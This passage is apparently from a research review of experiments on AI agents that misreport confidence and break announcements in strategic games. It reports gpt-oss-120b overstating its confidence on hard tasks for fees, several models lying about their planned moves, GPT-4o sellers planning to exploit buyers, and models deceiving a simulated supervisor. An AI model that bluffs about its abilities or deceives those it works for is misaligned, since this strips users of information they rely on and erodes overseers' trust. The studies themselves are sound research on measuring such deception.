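An agent can also avoid a test by getting the user to reject it, since she then never finds out that it would have failed. If she hires only when the agent reports high confidence, it can get rejected by truthfully admitting that a task is hard, so it has no need to understate its chances.

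An agent gains from understating its confidence only if the user treats low confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence. In such an equilibrium, a strategic agent reports low confidence on every easy task, to get hired, and high confidence on some hard ones, to get rejected and avoid the test. Honest agents make this equilibrium harder to sustain because they report high confidence on easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues proved that it can exist only if the user thinks the agent is more likely strategic than honest. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the agent is honest, for example, strategic agents would have to report high confidence on at least 43 percent of hard tasks.

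### What gpt-oss-120b reported

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b played the agent. The researchers told it the rules, the user's current beliefs, the weights on the two rounds and its true chance of success, either 0.85 or 0.15. They also told it that it was able and "strategic", and that its aim was to maximise its fees. Before choosing a report, the model had to state the payoff it expected in each round from each possible report.

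The experiment covered 25 combinations of beliefs and four sets of weights, with 20 trials for each kind of task, and produced 3,999 usable answers. The researchers calculated the user's response rather than having a person or second model play the user. They collected only first-round reports.

The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks, which it would probably fail, and on 98 percent of the easy ones. It had access to its exact chances of success, so the false claims can't be errors of self-assessment. The next table compares its bluffing rate with the equilibrium rate for cases where the user would hire an agent that reported high confidence.

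| Value of the first fee relative to the second | Model, if trust survives a failure | Equilibrium | Model, if trust ends after a failure | Equilibrium (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.33 | 64% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
| 0.82 | 58% | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| 1.86 | 75% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

The model did not always bluff on hard tasks where theory predicts that it would. It also bluffed more often in the last row even when its reputation was secure, a case where patience should make no difference. The close agreement in the upper right of the table is partly an artifact of averaging. Across the belief states behind those averages, equilibrium rates range from 14 to 93 percent, while the model's stayed between 52 and 62 percent. Its behaviour in these cases was closer to a stationary strategy than to the adaptive one in the theory.

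The model's stated payoffs help to explain its restraint. In cases where the user was certain to hire it after a report of high confidence, it put the chance of being hired at 68 percent on average. Where its reputation was secure, it was certain to get the second fee but expected less than half of it. When its stated payoffs favoured one report, it chose that report 95 percent of the time. That figure measures only internal consistency, since the model supplied both the payoffs and the choice, and it excludes the 31 percent of answers in which the two reports had equal stated payoffs.

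The prompt's wording strongly affected how often the model bluffed. Across five versions that described the same payoffs, the average bluffing rate ranged from 56 to 86 percent, and the main results come from the version with the lowest rate. In a sixth version, which didn't explain the user's objective, the model often assumed that a strategic agent must say the opposite of the truth, and Arghal and colleagues didn't use that version to estimate bluffing rates. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that this model will bluff for a fee than that it does so 56 percent of the time.

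In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions, once with a plain request for its confidence and once inside the game.

| | Plain request | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
| Correct answers when stated confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

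The gap between confidence and accuracy nearly doubled, from about 10 to 19 points, but only about a third of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain. The decline persisted when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer responses or dropped the instruction to reason. It is clearer that the confidence reports lost information, because 56 percent of those made inside the game were exactly 100 percent.

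### What the false reports cost the user

Arghal and colleagues measured the harm relative to how much the user would gain from having an honest agent instead of no agent. A strategic agent can eliminate this gain, as a single round shows. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the agent bluffs on 56 percent of the hard ones.

- Without the agent, the user earns 0.50 per task.
- With an honest agent, she earns 0.75 on easy tasks, by delegating, and 0.50 on hard ones, an average of 0.625.
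- With the strategic agent, if she believes every report, she earns only 0.05 on each hard task she delegates. Her average falls to 0.499, slightly less than without the agent.

Knowing how often the agent bluffs barely helps her. She can work out that a report of high confidence is right about the task only 64 percent of the time, so the chance of success after such a report is just under 60 percent. Her best response is to ignore the agent and earn 0.50. To earn more, she would have to know which reports were false, and the reports no longer contain that information.

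Averaged over all belief states, including those where the agent is probably honest, a trusting user lost 68 percent of the gains from delegation because of the model's reporting rule. About 71 percent of this loss came from lost information that no user could recover. A wary user who knew the reporting rule and was right about how common each type of agent was could recover the remaining 29 percent of the loss, but would still lose roughly 48 percent of the gains.

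Wariness can also hurt the user. If every agent were strategic and more than 73 percent were able, a user who knew the reporting rule but misjudged the agents' ability would do worse than a trusting user, because she would turn away too many agents worth hiring. If fewer than 64 percent were able, the trusting user would be better off hiring no agent.

These figures combine measured behaviour with the researchers' assumption that the strategic agent bluffs on every hard task in the second round. The theory predicts this, but the model bluffed less than predicted in the first round. Two thirds of the trusting user's loss falls in the second round. The estimate also depends on the prompt, and with other versions, the estimated loss is as high as 85 percent.

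### Broken announcements over ten rounds

The Confidence Game experiment measured only first-round reports, so it can't show how a model's honesty changes as a relationship develops. *When Agents Lie* follows groups of five models through ten rounds of six games. In each round, every model writes a private plan, publicly announces its action, and then acts. The models are GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

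These are not sender–receiver games of the kind described so far. No player has private information about a state, and all five both send messages and act on them. The announcements concern the players' own next moves, as in Fudenberg, Gao and Pei's model of a reputation for honesty. In groups made up of a single model, the share of broken announcements followed four patterns over time:

- It stayed high. In the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and so are tempted to order expensive meals, GPT-5.2 broke 90 to 100 percent of its announcements in every round.
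- It fell quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of the same game and 6 percent in the second, then between 12 and 28 percent.
- It fell gradually. In a game where the least hard-working player determines everyone's reward, Llama 4 Maverick's rate dropped from 72 to 10 percent over the ten rounds.
- It rose. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody pays a cost, GPT-5.2's rate went from 10 percent to between 33 and 38 percent by the fifth round.

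None of these matches the plan of building trust and then exploiting it. The rise in broken announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma comes closest, but it began early, and most of them were not in the private plans.

Models sometimes broke fewer announcements without treating the other players any better. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 shared a table in the Diner's Dilemma, both at first announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing expensive meals. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed the same. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, tended to respond to announcements as if they were binding. At a table with four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, its average payoff was 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude players.

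### Do models build trust in order to exploit it?

A one-round test can't answer this question because it has no later round in which the sender could exploit trust. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), for example, measures how honestly models advise a receiver whose interests differ from theirs, but only in a single exchange.

The clearest sign of late exploitation comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models. Many of the games were ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and similar problems, in which each player gains in the current round by not cooperating. The prompt stated the number of rounds. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

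| Model | First round | Up to round nine | Round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | above 54% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | gradual decline | 57% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% | below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's record resembles the phone seller's plan of nine honest rounds followed by a lie in the tenth. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is also the best reply to an opponent that cooperates until someone defects. The comparison is limited because the games involved actions without messages, and because the most capable models, including Gemini 3 Pro, faced programmed opponents and played each one only once per game. A sudden change in round ten also doesn't prove that the model cooperated earlier in order to exploit its opponent, because cooperation was already the best policy in those rounds against many of the programmed opponents.

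Smaller models may not plan for the end of the game at all. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but it didn't defect in the last round when that round was known. Models below that size behaved the same whether or not the end was fixed.

In small models, a regular cycle of cooperation and defection can look like a strategy for exploiting trust when it isn't one. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that, without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action after every round in 91.5 percent of its ten-round records. It did this even in a game where cooperation always gave the higher payoff, so the cycle can't have been a way to profit from trust. Letting players exchange messages reduced such switching from 64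 to 19 percent on average across four small models.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the phone market. Copies of GPT-4o played sellers and buyers for ten rounds. A seller earned $4 on a good product sold honestly and $6 on a poor one advertised as good, and buyers' ratings were public. When questioned before they acted, all the sellers indicated that they planned to exploit the final rounds. Yet only about 13 percent of all sales were of falsely advertised products, so the sellers' stated plans were a poor guide to what they did. Buyers had so much money that every product sold whatever the seller's rating. A seller that cared only about profit would therefore have cheated from the first round, and the experiment couldn't test whether the fear of losing sales kept sellers honest.

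When sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false, the share of falsely advertised sales fell to about 3 percent. Such a deposit makes cheating less profitable than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

In longer, less structured tasks, models have lost trust instead of building it. *LH-Deception* (2025) tested 11 models working under a simulated supervisor and found that small deceptions often grew into larger ones, reducing the supervisor's trust. Some models that appeared honest in short tests deceived the supervisor substantially in these longer ones. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that lies in a sustainability game were less effective when players could see one another's past actions, as reputation models would predict.

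### Assigned goals and a model's own aims

Most of these experiments gave the models a goal. The prompt for GPT-4o's sellers gave profit as their "sole objective", and *When Agents Lie* asked each model to maximise its own outcome. The results show how a model plays a role with given payoffs, but they don't show that gpt-oss-120b would seek fees, or overstate its confidence to a real user, without being given such a goal. It was already overconfident by about 10 points when the researchers simply asked it mathematics questions, but that request didn't reward false reports, so this looks like ordinary misjudgement. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human approval could give an agent a similar motive to seek engagement, but they didn't test this.

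In the conditions of *When Agents Lie* where models broke the most announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches were already in the model's private plan. This suggests intent, but the paper cautions that a plan is itself generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the action. Affonso is also cautious about motive. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round, which Affonso suggests may mean that it values cooperation for its own sake, or simply that it did not reason backwards from the end of the game.

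Any such disposition can also change between versions. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash.
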